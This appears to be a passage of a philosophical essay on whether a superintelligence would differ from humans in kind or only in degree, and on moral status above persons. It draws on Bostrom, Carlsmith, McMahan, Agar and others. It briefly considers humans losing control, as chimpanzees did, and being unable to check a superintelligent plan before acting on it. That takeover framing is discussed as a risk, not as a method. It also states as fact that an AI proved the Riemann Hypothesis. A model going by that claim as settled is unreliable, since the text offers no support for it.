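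Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two. All three could then achieve the same things in the end, even though they would differ in what they could do directly. This makes the gap above us harder to define. If a sped-up human mind could build a quality superintelligence, then ordinary people could presumably build one too, given enough time. They might still be unable to understand it, just as parents who are bad at mathematics can raise a mathematician.

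### One transition and a lot of culture

The most obvious objection to the argument by analogy is that it relies on a single case. We know of one transition from minds that couldn't build a civilization to minds that could. We can infer from it that such transitions are possible, but not how often they happen as intelligence increases. The case isn't even a random sample, because only a species that had gone through the transition could ask about it.

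Other increases in intelligence had much less dramatic results. Carlsmith calls the argument from our power over chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight," partly because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. A chimpanzee has about 400 times as many neurons as a mouse, which has about 70 million. That increase gave chimpanzees no power over the world's mice, yet after a further threefold increase, people had power over nearly everything. This counts against the fourth premise, that a large enough increase will bring a new capacity wherever it starts. If there was a threshold between chimpanzees and us, it was at a particular point, and the next one might be very far away or might not exist.

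A series of transitions can end, so earlier ones, such as the appearance of the first brains, don't show that there is another above us. For example, a finite-state machine gains a new capacity if we give it an unlimited stack, and another if it can also reread and change anything it has stored, which makes it as powerful as a Turing machine. Both changes produce a difference in kind, but as far as anyone knows, no physical machine can take a third step of this sort.

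Culture raises a different problem, because much of our power over chimpanzees doesn't come directly from our brains. Carlsmith notes that a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Bostrom writes that in about 5000 BC the world's productive capacity took two centuries to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level, and that it now takes ninety minutes. Growth by this measure has become more than a million times faster, although human brains have hardly changed.

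Having three times as many neurons made humans able to accumulate culture, and culture produced most of their power a very long time later. It is therefore misleading to say that the extra neurons produced the difference in power. Bostrom would probably agree, since the chapter on past developments mentions culture among the things our brains made possible. But if the crucial threshold was the ability to accumulate culture, humans have already crossed it. To justify predicting a second gap, we would need some other ability that differs from culture as much as culture differs from the habits of chimpanzees.

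One candidate for a gap above us is direct copying. A child needs years of school to learn a small part of what other people know, while a copy of an AI system starts with everything the original had learned. This would be an enormous advantage, but it still looks like a difference of degree, because people can pass on the same knowledge more slowly.

Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of what goes into their machines. This is a good reason not to assume that people will end up in the position of chimpanzees, though Carlsmith still worries that they might. This control matters less for whether people will understand the machines, since they can build something without being able to follow everything it does.

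### Is a superintelligence just better equipped?

Some critics think we should replace the word "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". When researchers explain how machines will surpass us, they mostly mention faster components, larger memories and easy copying. None of these is a new way to think. A crane can lift far more than a person, but it is still lifting. The critics accept that such a machine could do terrible damage by making ordinary mistakes very quickly and on a huge scale, but they deny that it would be a higher kind of mind.

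This criticism is fair to anyone who lists these advantages and then simply asserts that machines will think thoughts we could never have. But the same reasoning would also eliminate the gap between other animals and us. Human neurons are much like those of other apes, and we have more of them, so one could call a human a super-equipped ape. Those who think greater capacity explains human intelligence accept that description, and also believe the added capacity made us different in kind.

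People often point out that water turns into steam, and the critics answer that steam obeys the same physical laws as water. That is true, but worms also obey the same physical laws as people. If a difference in kind required new physical laws, no two animals would differ in kind.

The list of advantages is also too short. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks that digital minds could have dedicated systems for subjects in which we have to rely on slow general reasoning. Our visual system is a dedicated system of this kind, and it lets us see at a glance that a cup is about to fall off a table. A machine might see just as easily that a computer program contains a mistake, or that a treaty won't last. People can often reach such conclusions with enough work, so a dedicated system doesn't prove a difference in kind either, though it is more than extra speed and memory.

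One version of the super-equipped argument is an attempted proof that nothing is above us. In this version, intelligence is the ability to resolve incoherence under constraints, such as limited resources, incomplete information or conflicting demands, and there are exactly eight ways, or modes, of doing this. A mind that uses all eight as well as possible would therefore have reached the limit of intelligence.

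The count of eight is doubtful. The argument is based on four kinds of response (reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring and reorganizing) and three kinds of constraint (resources, information and structure), which make twelve combinations. Reaching eight requires a reason to exclude four of them, and a reason to think that there are no other responses or constraints.

Even if there are exactly eight modes, we learn little from a complete list of broad categories about what minds can do within them. Every digital computer can be built from a single type of logic gate, NAND, yet some computers are more powerful than others. We could also ask whether worms have all eight modes. A worm that lets go of a jammed leaf and grips it somewhere else seems to be reallocating its effort. If worms have all eight, the list can't identify how we differ from them, so it can't rule out a similar difference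 above us. If they lack some, somebody should be able to say which ones and test it.

The same version of the argument claims that if a machine's answer can't be explained to people even in principle, the answer isn't intelligent. On this view, a mathematician whose proof no colleague could ever follow has failed to communicate a proof rather than produced a superior one. But people already judge machines differently. For example, computers confirmed Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before people could explain its hardest part. People may well explain it later, so it isn't an example of something inexplicable, but it shows that we can recognize a success before we understand it.

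We can also check a machine's answers outside mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, and biologists compare its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory. If the predictions were only noise, they wouldn't match. A machine whose reasoning we could never follow could also pass this kind of test.

The claim also makes human understanding part of the definition of intelligence. If the definition used chimpanzee understanding instead, calculus wouldn't count as intelligent, since nobody can explain it to a chimpanzee. Experts can usually explain their subject to people who have enough time and interest, but those people have the same kind of brain, so this tells us little about what a very different mind could explain to us.

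### The lord and the gunpowder

Many people who worry about superintelligence don't think it matters whether the difference is one of kind. A medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder could watch a stranger mix charcoal, sulfur and saltpeter outside the castle and not realize that the stranger is about to blow up the gate. The two have the same sort of brain, and the stranger may not even be cleverer, but a fairly small difference in knowledge leaves the lord as helpless as a chimpanzee would be.

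A difference in reliability can have equally large effects. Someone who makes a mistake in 5% of steps will complete a 100-step plan without a mistake only about once in 170 attempts. A machine that made mistakes in 0.000001% of steps would have a 99% chance of completing a million-step plan without one. The person could eventually do the same by checking each step several times, so the difference is one of degree, but the checking would take too long for anyone to compete with the machine that way.

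This seems right about any single encounter but is less convincing over a longer period, because differences of degree can shrink. Someone could teach the lord to make gunpowder in an afternoon. Europeans were writing about it by the 1260s and had cannons by the 1320s, so no one group kept the advantage to itself. People could in principle learn what a superintelligence is doing, check its reasons and perhaps copy its methods if they differ from it only in degree, but no amount of teaching would help if they differ in kind.

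People might be able to understand a superintelligence's plan only after a thousand years of study, long after the plan was finished. The gap between its intelligence and ours would still be a difference of degree, but for anyone who had to decide this week whether to trust the plan, it would have the same practical effect as a difference in kind.

### A moral status above ours

Philosophers have a similar dispute about moral status, which is how much a being counts morally in its own right. Most people think a person counts for more than a sheep, but it is less clear whether anything could count for more than a person.

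Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that another such gap above us was unlikely. In the passages that Agar quotes, Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons, hold others accountable and be held accountable by them has the full status of a person. Some people are much better at this than others, but we don't think they count for more. So a being with even greater abilities would presumably be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being."

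McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects Buchanan is right about merely improving the abilities we have. But just as our abilities grew out of those of animals, various improvements might together produce a new ability, such as experiencing other people's feelings directly while reflecting on them. McMahan imagines "supra-persons," whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If killing one innocent person were justified only to save about a thousand others, saving 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify it. McMahan concedes that such speculations prove nothing.

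Agar thinks moral status can have several thresholds, like the levels in a language school, where a student can improve a lot within the intermediate class and still have an advanced class above. Since rocks, sentient animals and persons already have three different statuses, Agar expects a fourth. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also argues that Buchanan's reply to worries about a status above persons fails.

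Buchanan's view, like Deutsch's view of intelligence, has one threshold and nothing above it. Agar's argument resembles the comparison with worms and has a similar weakness. Its three statuses give only two steps, and the step from rocks to sheep is the ability to feel at all rather than better reasoning.

The two disputes could still have different answers. A machine that understood things we never could would outrank us morally only if that ability mattered morally. We don't think brilliant mathematicians count for more than other people, and the machine might have no feelings. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, even argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than ours. They could control their mental states, which would make them less vulnerable, and Gray thinks moral status depends on vulnerability. This seems to imply that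 people who have learned to bear pain calmly count for less than the rest of us, which is hard to accept.
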